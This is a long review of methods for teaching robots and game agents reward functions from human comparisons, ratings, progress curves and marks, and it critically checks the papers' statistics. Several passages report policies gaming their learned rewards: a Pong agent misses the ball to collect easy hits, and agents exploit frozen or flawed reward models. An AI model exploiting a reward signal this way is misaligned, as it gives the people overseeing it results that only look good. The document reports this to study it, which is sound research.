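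Mistakes explain part of the gap. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong, and when the researchers added mistakes to synthetic labels at those rates, performance fell slightly in most games but badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The contractors also tried to be helpful by judging more than the score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

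The second cause is that the contractors wanted something slightly different from the game score, and the reward model learned what they wanted, which is not really an error. The researchers could see the difference because they had a score to compare with, but someone designing a new behaviour has no such score.

### How later methods save answers

Later methods learn more from each answer by also using information from other sources. Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE system changes the 2017 method in two ways. First, before anyone answers a question, the agent explores and is rewarded for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The first clips then show varied movements instead of aimless twitching, so they are easier to tell apart. Second, the system keeps all the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes, so the policy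 can keep learning from it.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 labels, did not do as well as its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two further sources of labels. When the reward model predicts with at least 99% probability which of two unlabelled clips a viewer would prefer, SURF treats that prediction as a label. It also shortens each labelled clip from 60 steps to between 45 and 55 and keeps the original label, assuming that the viewer's preference would stay the same. In a task where a robot arm opens a window, this reduced the number of labels needed to match training on the true reward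 from PEBBLE's 2,500 to 400. Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different way of learning from unlabelled clips in 2018, with little benefit.

Park and colleagues write that a budget of 100 or 1,000 answers takes "only few human minutes". At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, this is right for 100 answers, which take 5 to 8 minutes, but 1,000 would take 50 to 83 minutes.

A designer can also start from a rough reward function. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a correction to it:

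$$\text{reward} = \text{rough reward} + \text{learned correction}$$

The rough reward may be a person's guess (such as the distance between the gripper and the object), a function written by a language model, or a function learned from demonstrations. The comparisons then train only the correction. When the researchers cut the number of synthetic labels per round from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while correcting a guess or a language model's function kept the success rate at 85% or more. A guess with its sign reversed did no lasting harm, because the correction trained on the comparisons reversed it.

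The experiments that use the fewest human labels so far work with existing recordings. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a neural network already trained on videos of people to represent movement. It turns each clip into a list of numbers, and similar clips get similar lists. An optimal transport calculation then matches labelled clips with unlabelled ones by spreading a fixed amount of weight from each labelled clip over the unlabelled clips, with more weight going to close matches.

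Suppose a viewer preferred clip B to clip A, and nobody has compared X and Y. With invented numbers, the calculation might produce these weights:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B (preferred) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X resembles the rejected clip and Y the preferred one. The software multiplies the weights for this matching (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), subtracts the product for the opposite matching (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The score here is 0.6, so the software records that Y is better than X. With more labelled pairs, it adds up their contributions, and it discards scores too close to zero.

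The researchers started with 10 labelled pairs per task and drew another 10,000 or 50,000 pairs from old recordings. Across four sets of recordings of walking and hopping robots, this approach scored 92.8 on average, compared with 93.6 for the true reward and 65.3 for the same learning method with only the 10 labelled pairs. In four robot-arm tasks, the average success rates were 67.6% for this approach, 71.0% for the true reward and 31.0% for the 10 labelled pairs alone.

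### How far these results depend on synthetic labels

Nearly all the savings in the previous paragraphs come from experiments with synthetic labels. Park and colleagues used no human answers. They write that human answers would be ideal but would make it hard to evaluate algorithms quickly and quantitatively.

Labelling clips with a program probably makes the methods look better than they would with human labels. A program makes no mistakes and compares clips only by their total reward, whereas the participants in Knox and colleagues' delivery game also considered where the van was heading. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes using a task in which a robot arm presses a button. An existing pairwise method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the synthetic labels were wrong, and 2.3% of the time when 15% were wrong. With a hand-written rough reward, the figures were 98.8% and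 46.0%. An error rate of 10% is within the range that Ibarz and colleagues found among their contractors.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked two stored sets of human comparisons of clips showing a simulated robot hand handling a pen. It found that 60% of the answers in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward. The paper treats this as noise and attributes its method's weak results on these tasks to it. But random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time, so the 60% rate suggests that some viewers may have been judging by a different standard, or looking for something that the reward function does not measure.

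*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* used synthetic labels for its main results and added a test with crowdsourced labels. The paper suggests that the tested methods may have difficulty capturing crowdsourced labels because different people may have preferred different things, while its own method assumes a single viewer.

Human answers do not always give worse results than synthetic ones. For one set of recordings of a hopping robot, Luu and colleagues used human labels because no existing method had worked with synthetic ones, even in large numbers. With 10 human labels, their method scored 91.1, against 87.5 for the true reward. In PEBBLE's human experiments, a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward function achieved top scores by walking on one leg, and 200 human answers were enough to make it use both. Synthetic labels computed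 from that reward function would probably not penalise the one-legged walk.

### How many answers people need to give

The label-saving methods have had fewer and smaller tests with people. Lee and colleagues judged one-second clips themselves. They used 50 answers to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole, 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and 50 to teach a hopping robot to do a backflip. The backflip in the 2017 paper took 900. This suggests a large saving in answers, but neither paper measured the quality of its backflips, and the viewers in both studies knew exactly how the system worked.

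Cao and colleagues recruited five volunteers for the window-opening task. The volunteers gave 20 answers every 10,000 steps, 400 in total. PEBBLE performed poorly with this number of answers, while the version with a rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often. However, the interface showed each clip's total reward above the video. Cao and colleagues meant the total as a loose guide, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that such displays pull people's answers towards the number shown. The volunteers may therefore have agreed with the reward function more than they would have without the display.

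The most recent test on a physical robot is by Luu and colleagues, who recorded 50 attempts at each of two tasks by steering an arm from a keyboard. Half of the attempts succeeded. A person then compared 5 pairs of clips for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. Using the extra labels, the policies succeeded in 8 of 10 banana trials and 7 of 10 drawer trials, compared with 5 of 10 on each task using the human answers alone. This is weak evidence that the extra labels help, because there were so few trials. If both banana policies were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time.

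| Test with human answers | Viewers | Answers | Other information | Human time for answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Mostly contractors | 700 | None | About 35 to 60 minutes* |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Contractors | 5,500 | None | Up to 5 hours |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | Contractors | 3,400 or 6,800 | Expert demonstrations | About 4.5 or 9 hours* |
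| Lee and colleagues, robots | The researchers | 50 to 200 | The agent's own exploration | At most 1 hour |
| Cao and colleagues, robot arm | Five volunteers | 400 | A rough reward function | About 20 to 33 minutes* |
| Luu and colleagues, physical arm | One person at a time | 5 or 10 | 50 recorded attempts and a video network | Under a minute* |

*Calculated from the number of answers, at 750 an hour for Ibarz and colleagues and 3 to 5 seconds each for the others.

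A skilled viewer can therefore expect to give between 50 and a few hundred answers to teach a simple simulated robot a new movement. A robot-arm task needs several hundred, even with a rough reward to start from, and the Atari results still depend on thousands. Five or 10 answers can be enough when somebody already has recordings in which the robot sometimes succeeds. For the banana task, somebody had to steer the arm through 50 attempts to make those recordings, which must have taken far longer than answering five questions.

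## Experiments with videos of whole policies

ICPL needs no recordings or demonstrations, unlike the method that learned the banana task from five answers. In each round, a viewer picks the best and worst of six policy videos, and Yu and colleagues count only 49 comparisons for an entire search. Most of the information missing from the viewer's answers comes from a language model, which already contains a lot of information about robots, physics and reward functions. This makes the experiments hard to interpret, since a good result may come from the viewer's answers or from the language model.

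### From a pick to a new program

ICPL stands for In-Context Preference Learning. "In context" means the language model learns only from its prompt, while its parameters stay fixed. Before training in each round, software test-runs the six reward functions, and the model replaces any that fail until all six work.

After a person picks the best and worst videos, the next prompt tells the model to modify the program behind the best one and not to build on the program behind the worst. The prompt includes a training log with the maximum, mean and minimum of each reward term at regular intervals, for both programs and for the winners of all earlier rounds. A second language model adds a description of how each winner differs from the previous one. The log helps to identify reward terms that the policy can't influence, because they hardly change during training. The prompt suggests rescaling,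 rewriting or dropping these terms.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, with synthetic picks. The table shows how the best program of each round weighted its terms:

| Round | Speed | Closeness to a target speed | Small actions | Upright posture | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none | 5.80 |
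| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none | 6.11 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | none | 7.92 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none | 8.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.23 |

The model also changed how steeply some terms fall off. Most of the improvement came while it shifted weight towards speed. The task description already asked for speed, so the example alone doesn't prove that the picks caused the shift. It does show that a person can read what changed between rounds, which is an advantage of reward code.

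A viewer who picks a video selects the whole program behind it, including parts with no visible effect. In a search that a volunteer guided on the same task, the winning programs of the first four rounds all had three terms that the language model had labelled as penalties for force, extreme joint angles and large actions. Each had the form $e^{-x/T}$, where x is the amount of force, bending or action and T is a constant. This expression is largest when x is zero, and the programs subtracted it, so they slightly rewarded force, bending and large actions instead of penalising them. The weights were 0.01 to 0.02, and the values of the expressions were often close to zero, so the error made little difference to the running. A viewer could not have noticed it in the videos, and the language model adjusted the constants from round to round without correcting the sign.

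### Where the 49 comparisons come from

Yu and colleagues count a pick among K videos as K − 1 comparisons to find the best and K − 2 to find the worst. After N rounds, the viewer also compares the N winners to choose the final policy, which takes N − 1. The total is

$$Q = N\,[(K-1) + (K-2)] + (N-1) = 2N(K-1) - 1$$

With six videos and five rounds, this gives nine comparisons per round, four at the end, and 49 in total.

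The five picks carry at most 4.9 bits each and the final choice at most 2.3, so the viewer provides at most about 27 bits, compared with 49 for the same number of independent comparisons. The language model writes no more programs after the fifth round, so only the first four picks, with at most 20 bits, affect any reward function. The remaining answers only help to choose among policies that already exist.

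Nearly half of the comparisons in each round are used to find the worst video, and it is unclear whether this helps. In tests with synthetic picks, the researchers first removed the history of earlier winners from the prompt. Removing the worst program as well then raised the score in four tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in two. The largest loss was in opening a cabinet, where the score fell from 1.00 to 0.51. If viewers picked only the best video, a search would take 29 comparisons.

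### The claim of a thirtyfold saving

Yu and colleagues used synthetic answers to test ICPL on nine tasks from IsaacGym, a simulator for training robots. They compared it with three methods that learn a reward model (PEBBLE, SURF and PrefPPO). PrefPPO trains its policies with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as ICPL. Every method got the top score on the two easiest tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, with 49 answers or fewer. The results on the other seven tasks were very different. The table gives the highest score that any of the three reward-model methods achieved, and higher is better in every row.

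| Task | Best rival, 49 labels | Best rival, 15,000 labels | Language model with no answers | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: hover near a point | −1.07 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Anymal: four-legged robot follows commands | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Ant: four-legged robot runs | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid: two-legged robot runs | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
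| Franka: arm opens a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand: hand turns an object | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| AllegroHand: hand turns an object | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

The researchers conclude that ICPL reduces human effort by at least 30 times. This figure probably comes from their tests of the rival methods with 1,500 labels, about 31 times ICPL's 49. The rival methods hadn't matched ICPL with 15,000 labels either, so the same reasoning would give a reduction of more than 300 times.

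However, the fourth column of the table shows that most of this advantage does not come from human answers. In this control, called OpenLoop, the language model writes 30 reward functions from the task description and the environment's code, without human feedback. In all seven tasks, it still beats every rival method that uses 15,000 labels. The rivals start with an untrained network, so they have to learn from labels even the most basic facts about a task, such as that a hand should not drop the object.

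ICPL also trains more policies than the rival methods. One ICPL search trains 30, and the published score is the highest of five searches, so it is the best of 150 policies by the task's true score. A rival method trains one policy per run, so its score is the best of five. This difference helps ICPL, but the rival methods' scores vary too little between runs for it to explain gaps as large as those in the hand tasks.

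The experiment also provides little evidence about short clips. Rollouts in these tasks vary in length, so the researchers trained PrefPPO's reward model on pairs of whole rollouts. They had tried padding the rollouts to equal length and cutting them into clips, but this didn't work well. For SURF, they switched off the step that shortens labelled clips. A neural network therefore had to infer which of many steps led to each verdict, a problem that short clips reduce. This may be one reason why PEBBLE and SURF did much worse here than in their own papers.

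More labels didn't always help the pairwise methods. When the number of labels rose from 1,500 to 15,000, SURF's score on the cabinet task fell from 0.80 to 0.55, and PEBBLE's score on Ant fell from 9.36 to 8.54. A shortage was probably no longer limiting them by 1,500 labels. With only 49 labels, they also had the disadvantage that their reward models stopped changing once the labels ran out, while the policies kept training. Ibarz and colleagues found that policies could exploit a frozen reward model.

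ICPL's synthetic picks also used information that a video could not provide. The software ranked the six policies by their average score over many parallel copies of the environment, so a policy rarely ranked highly through luck. A person watching one video of each policy sees a much smaller sample. The synthetic labels for the competing methods compared individual rollouts.

A fairer comparison would give both methods a language model. Cao and colleagues came close to this when they used comparisons to correct a language model's rough reward function. Their method worked much better than ordinary PEBBLE when labels were scarce, so a method that compares clips might achieve much of ICPL's reduction in human feedback. No experiment in this section tests the query format alone, which would require keeping the language model, the training and how the answer is used the same, and varying only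 whether the viewer watches a clip or a whole rollout.

### What the viewer's answers add

Comparing ICPL with the no-feedback control gives a better estimate of how much the picks help, because both use a language model and train 30 policies per search. With synthetic picks, ICPL scored 40% higher than the control on ShadowHand, 29% higher on Ant, 11% higher on Humanoid and 5% higher on AllegroHand. The cabinet task left no room for improvement. Perfect picks therefore help the model write better programs, but by far less than the comparison with the rivals suggests.

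Another test compared picks of the best and worst policies with exact scores. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model also revises reward code, gives the model its best program's score on the task's true measure. Yu and colleagues limited Eureka to six programs per round, the same as ICPL. Eureka scored lower than ICPL on Ant (10.86) and ShadowHand (11.53), slightly higher on AllegroHand (25.25), and about the same on the other tasks. Exact scores therefore gave no clear advantage over the picks.

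The researchers then replaced the synthetic picks with picks by real people. They recruited seven volunteers with no experience of the tasks. Five of them guided searches on standard tasks, and two worked on a humanoid jump that had no reward function. The researchers left out the three standard tasks that the language model solved without feedback and one that people could not judge from video. The table gives the best score from five searches, with the standard deviation in brackets.

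| Task | No feedback | Volunteers' picks | Synthetic picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.018 (0.29) | −0.020 (0.09) |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 11.14 (0.37) | 12.04 (1.69) |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 8.39 (0.53) | 9.23 (0.93) |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 10.74 (0.92) | 13.23 (1.88) |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 24.13 (6.52) | 25.03 (3.72) |

Searches guided by volunteers had a higher best score than searches without feedback in all five tasks, but Yu and colleagues claim an improvement in only three. Some caution is justified, because the difference is about 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand, and in every task it is smaller than the standard deviation of the searches without feedback.

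The best of five is also a poor summary, because it favours a method whose results vary widely. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five lies about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so subtracting that amount from the best score gives a rough estimate of the average score. The estimate rises from 6.6 without feedback to 10.7 with volunteers for Ant, from 6.6 to 9.7 for ShadowHand, and from 6.4 to 7.8 for Humanoid. The volunteers may therefore have made poor searches much rarer while raising the best result only a little. For the other two tasks, the scores vary too much for the estimate to be useful.

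These estimates are based on five searches per task and assume a particular distribution of scores. The control's scores in the volunteer experiment are identical to those in the synthetic experiment, which used a 2023 version of GPT-4, while the volunteers worked with the newer GPT-4o. Some of the apparent benefit of human picks may therefore come from a better language model.

At the end of a search, the volunteers had to choose the final policy by eye, whereas in the synthetic experiments the final policy was the one with the highest true score. If the control's final policy was also chosen by true score, it had an advantage, and the table understates what the volunteers' picks contributed.

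### A jump without a formula

The human-like jump is closer to the tasks people need such a system for, because nobody had a score for it. The most common result was a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and lowers the first leg to stay in the air longer. This would have satisfied a formula that measured height above the ground.

In the first round, one volunteer rejected a robot that left the ground with a leg-lift jump and chose one that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never took off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Programs that produced the leg-lift jump improved little when the language model revised them, so picking the most successful jump in the first round would probably have led to a worse result.

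The volunteer was judging which behaviour could develop into a good jump, not which jump was best. A reward model fitted to the same answer would have scored staying on the ground above taking off. The language model could interpret the pick more loosely, as a sign that the legs should work together. A simple pick can therefore guide a search well even when it would be misleading as data for a reward model.

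To test the result, Yu and colleagues ran five searches without feedback, with 36 programs each, and had a volunteer choose the best of the resulting videos. They then showed 20 other volunteers that video and one from ICPL in random order, and 17 preferred the one from ICPL. If people had no preference, ICPL would get at least 17 of the 20 votes about once in 800 tries. Both methods used a language model and had a person choose the final video, so this comparison is better matched than the one with the pairwise methods. But the 20 judges compared just two videos, so their agreement on which jump was better doesn't show how often ICPL would produce a better one.

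Yu and colleagues also observed that success depends on how varied the first six programs are. If no robot does anything like the desired movement, the viewer has nothing promising to pick. The pairwise loop has the same weakness in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Many viewers and a larger population

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) also had a language model write reward code and people judge the policies, but it used many more people and kept more of the programs. Viewers compared two videos of 30 to 40 seconds at a time and could declare a tie. They also ticked boxes for which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which needed improvement. Software turned the ticks into sentences for the language model's prompt.

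The comparisons give each policy an Elo rating, as in chess. Every policy starts at 1,500 points. When policies A and B have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for A and its new rating are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(\text{result} - E_A)$$

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. Suppose A has 1,600 points and B has 1,500. A's expected result is 0.64, so it gains about 12 points if viewers prefer it and loses about 20 if they prefer B.

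The Elo model is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with a gap of 174 Elo points corresponding to a difference of 1 between two clips' total rewards. But each Elo rating applies to a whole policy, so nobody has to divide it among the steps of a rollout or train a neural network to predict it. The ticked boxes also give the language model more information about the reasons for a verdict than ICPL's picks do.

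Hazra and colleagues evolve a population of programs. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 new programs. About half the time it changes one term of an existing program, and otherwise it combines terms from two. Programs with higher ratings are more likely to become parents. The population is divided into 13 groups, and a new program joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average. REvolve keeps several good programs, whereas ICPL uses only the winner of each round as the template for the next. A promising program can therefore survive in REvolve even if it loses a comparison because of an unlucky rollout or a viewer's mistake.

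In REvolve, ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 judgements over seven generations. That is 29 times ICPL's 49 comparisons and twice the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected for a robot task. A search in which people judge whole policies can therefore still need many judgements. REvolve trains more policies than ICPL, 112 against 30, but it also collects about 12 judgements per policy, while ICPL collects fewer than two.

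### Human feedback against automatic feedback

Hazra and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks: driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. To find out what the human feedback contributed, they built an automatic version in which a hand-written formula rated each policy. The formula for the humanoid, for example, gave the average forward speed if the robot stayed upright for the whole rollout and zero if it fell. The prompt in this version contained statistics about the reward terms during training instead of the viewers' ticks. They also ran Eureka with both human and automatic feedback.

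Human feedback gave better results than automatic feedback in all three tasks, for both REvolve and Eureka, even though the researchers measured the results with the same formulas that the automatic versions had used to select programs. The people giving feedback never saw these formulas. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the formulas for the humanoid and the hand gave the language model too little information, since they reduce the behaviour to a speed or the number of steps taken. The driving formula covers speed, collisions and position on the road, and automatic REvolve improved more on that task.

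Evaluators who had not taken part in the search then compared videos of the best policies. The table shows the policies' ratings. Its last two columns show how often viewers should prefer the human-guided policy to the automatic one, according to the Elo formula.

| Task | REvolve, human | REvolve, automatic | Eureka, human | Eureka, automatic | Expected preference, REvolve | Expected preference, Eureka |
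|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,575 | 1,529 | 1,499 | 1,411 | 57% | 62% |
| Humanoid | 1,586 | 1,514 | 1,557 | 1,434 | 60% | 67% |
| Robot hand | 1,594 | 1,524 | 1,522 | 1,443 | 60% | 61% |

The evaluators also rated policies trained on reward functions written by experts. These policies came last in every task, with 1,397 to 1,415 points. In the driving task, the evaluators rated a recording of a human driver at 1,586 points, only 11 points above REvolve.

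The differences in rating between human and automatic feedback are modest. The real differences could be larger, because all policies start at 1,500 points and a single comparison can move a rating by at most 32. But Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds, because training the 16 policies of one generation took one to two days, and two runs are too few to show how much the results vary. Human feedback did better in all six comparisons, which is stronger evidence than the size of any one difference. If human feedback made no difference, this would happen by chance only about once in 64 tries, assuming the comparisons are independent.

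The test doesn't separate the value of the viewers' choices from the value of the boxes they ticked, because the automatic versions replaced both. Viewers might have helped mainly by telling the language model what was wrong. But unlike the comparison between ICPL and the pairwise methods, the experiment does hold the model's prior knowledge constant. The researchers also renamed the environment's variables and left the simulator's name out of the prompts to make GPT-4 less likely to reproduce memorised reward code.

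A finished reward program can be reused to train a new policy in a new environment without further human feedback. In a driving simulation with heavier traffic, a car trained on REvolve's best program scored 0.68, compared with 0.57 for Eureka's program, 0.48 for the experts' program and 0.75 for a human driver. But the car drove for an average of only 135 of the 1,000 steps before the episode ended, while the human finished all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. The viewers had approved of the program after watching it applied in lighter traffic.

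### People who guide and people who judge

Many papers on reward code include a human study, but the participants may not have influenced the search. If they only compared finished policies, their answers measure how good the result looks, not whether human feedback is an efficient way to obtain it. People did guide the search in ICPL and REvolve. Others, who had not guided it, judged the jump and gave REvolve's final ratings, which avoids the risk that viewers favour behaviour they helped to create.

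Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) also had people guide the search, in their work on expressive movement in four-legged robots. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a language model proposes sets of parameters for the reward function, people rank the resulting runs, and preference learning uses the rankings to find the best parameters. This combines the two approaches. The language model supplies the candidates, as in ICPL, but the method fits a numerical model of people's preferences to their rankings instead of putting the rankings back into a prompt.

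Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, gave people a smaller role. Their system trained five racing agents per round for a video game, and a model that can interpret video chose the best one. A researcher then wrote a comment on that agent, which went into the prompt for the next round. The team ran ten searches with human comments and ten with comments written by a language model. All ten final agents from the searches with human comments stayed within the limits for colliding with other cars and leaving the track, compared with three from the other searches. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, and the same language model wrote the code in both groups. But all the human comments came from one person who knew the system well. Ten other people compared pairs of videos to check the video model's choices, but their answers did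 not affect the search.

In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), people judged only the result. During its search, ROOT keeps a record of every reward program it has tried and how the resulting policy behaved, and a model that can interpret video watches the policies. The researchers asked people about three gaits: a crab-like sideways crawl, a spider-like creep, and a canter by a four-legged robot. Each rater read a description of the gait and watched two videos, one from ROOT and one from another method, with neutral labels and in random order. They then said which video matched the description better, or that they saw no clear difference.

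Raters preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the comparisons, depending on the gait, not counting undecided answers. The lowest figure is barely above chance. The percentages also combine the results against five other methods of very different quality. On the sideways crawl, for example, ROOT scored 48% on a measure of whether the legs touched the ground in the right pattern, while the other methods scored from 1% to 65%. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that this measure misses part of what people look for, because raters preferred ROOT although some methods scored higher on it. But ROOT could have won mostly against the weak methods and lost to the strongest one, so the combined percentage can't support that conclusion.

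## Experiments with scores, comments and marks on one video

A pairwise comparison records which of two clips a rater preferred, but not whether the robot in either clip succeeded, or when and why it went wrong. For example, a rater may prefer one robot's spider-like creep to another's while thinking that neither looks much like a spider. People can give the missing information about a single video by scoring it, marking moments in it or commenting on it.

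### Scores for whole rollouts

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot to grasp objects, a task for which they knew of no reliable automatic measure of success. An expert rated some of the robot's attempts, and software fitted a reward model to the ratings while the robot continued to learn. The reward model also worked for a similar task.

In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) used software to choose which attempts an expert should rate. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts similar ratings for similar attempts and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They compared several standard rules for choosing attempts and added their own, expected policy divergence, which is based on how much a rating is likely to change the policy. They tested this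 rule on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

A single score doesn't show which part of the rollout earned it. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) measured the effect of this in *From Words To Rewards*, using a small grid world where an agent had to follow a hidden path in ten steps. In one simulated condition, a program counted how many steps were on the path and credited that total equally to every square the agent had visited. In another, the program judged each square separately. After four rounds, the agent given separate judgements took less than half as many steps off the path as the agent given totals. It also found the exact path in 25% of runs, compared with none for the agent given totals. The program made no mistakes in either condition, so the difference came entirely from giving the whole rollout one number.

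The researchers also asked people to type short ratings such as "amazing" or "horrible", which software converted into scores. These ratings never led to the exact path either. Most were negative, and a negative rating indicates that something was wrong but not where the agent should go instead.

### Drawing a progress curve

A viewer can avoid this problem by scoring every moment. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, built an interface in which an annotator moves through a video and draws a curve of the robot's progress towards the goal. The curve's values range from 0 to 1, and a green band at the top marks the values reserved for frames where the robot has achieved the goal. One person can annotate hundreds of frames per minute this way.

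The annotators largely agreed on which moments in a video were better, but often disagreed on how high to draw the curve. The researchers therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of frames within a video. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model's reward should be at least 0.1 higher there, and any shortfall adds to the loss.

Suppose one annotator draws 0.3 just before the robot grasps a block and 0.6 just after, while another draws 0.5 and 0.8. If the model predicts 0.40 and 0.45, its gap is 0.05 short of the required 0.1, so each curve adds 0.05 to the loss. A separate term for success requires a predicted reward of at least 0.9 for frames the annotator placed above 0.85, and at most 0.7 for frames below 0.85. The model therefore learns the difference between nearly finished and finished, which it couldn't learn from the order of frames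 alone.

Annotators drew curves for 894 episodes of lifting a green object and 1,201 of stacking it on a red one. The reward models then scored a store of 37,900 recorded episodes, most of which nobody had annotated for these tasks, and the policies learned from the stored recordings alone. The researchers tested each policy on a physical arm from ten starting positions in each of three conditions:

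| Task | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green object | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack it on the red object | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Much of this success came from the store of recordings. When the researchers kept the reward model but used only recordings of the task itself, the arm never succeeded at lifting the object and succeeded at stacking it in only one of 30 trials. The experiments show how a fixed amount of annotation can make a much larger set of old recordings useful for a new task. They compare training data and learning algorithms, so they don't show whether curves work better than pairwise comparisons.

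In a smaller experiment, a person kept annotating during training. The arm had to insert a USB key into a computer port, and training started from 100 annotated demonstrations. Over the next eight hours, the annotator drew about 65 more curves, and the policy's success rate passed 80%. The researchers repeated the experiment three times.

Annotators also used curves to correct the reward model. Early versions often gave high rewards to unwanted behaviour, and the policies exploited these errors. An annotator drew curves for episodes that showed the problem, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy. Each task typically needed two or three such cycles.

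Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that curves don't suit tasks in which speed matters or movements repeat, such as walking. A walking robot returns to much the same posture with every stride, so no posture is closer to the goal than another.

### Marking progress and mistakes

Annotators can mark only the moments that stand out in a video, instead of judging every moment as they must when drawing a curve. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) used marks to train an agent in a simulated house. A person gave the agent instructions and asked it questions for five minutes, and annotators later watched the recording. They clicked wherever the agent had made clear progress towards the current instruction or a clear mistake. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, they marked picking up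 the roll as positive and dropping it as negative.

The researchers chose marks because two of these recordings are hard to compare. The rooms, requests and conversations differ, and two recordings that start identically soon diverge. So the researchers adapted the Bradley-Terry model to compare two moments in the same recording. A neural network assigns a value U to everything up to a given moment. The probability that a later moment is better than an earlier one has the same form as for two clips, but the difference in U replaces the difference in total reward.

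A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The software skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The reward for each step is the change in U during that step.

In an example with invented numbers, U is 0.2 at the start and 1.2 when the agent holds the roll. It falls to 0.3 when the agent drops the roll, returns to 1.2 when the agent picks it up, and reaches 2.5 when the roll is in the bathtub. The four changes are +1.0, −0.9, +0.9 and +1.3. They add up to 2.3, the difference between the final and initial values. If the agent got one point for each pick-up, it could collect points forever by dropping the roll and picking it up again. If the reward is the change in U, the drop subtracts about as much as the next pick-up adds, provided U returns to its earlier level.

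Annotators made 5.1 million marks in about 365,000 episodes, an average of about 14 per episode. The researchers also created examples of failure by replacing a recording's instruction with one from another recording. The behaviour then no longer matched the instruction, so the reward model had to learn to use the instruction.

The agent first learned by imitating people. After further training with the learned reward, it succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 93% of the human success rate in the same role. On a test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the agent trained only by imitation. Agents trained on exact, programmed rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged them on more varied requests. The marks therefore captured something about ordinary requests that the programmed rewards missed.

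The method treats every mark as equally important and depends on people recognising progress. Abramson and colleagues warn that this can make an agent short-sighted. For example, an agent may have to take apart a badly built tower before it can build a stable one. If annotators usually mark the removal of a block as a mistake, the agent may learn to leave the bad tower standing.

### From a comment to a line of code

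A mark shows when something went wrong, but not what the agent should have done. A comment can include both. Eureka and Text2Reward, a similar system from 2023, can revise their reward code in response to comments. But Martín-Urcelay and colleagues point out that the researchers themselves wrote the comments in those experiments. They knew what information the language model needed, so the results are weak evidence of how well other people's comments would work.

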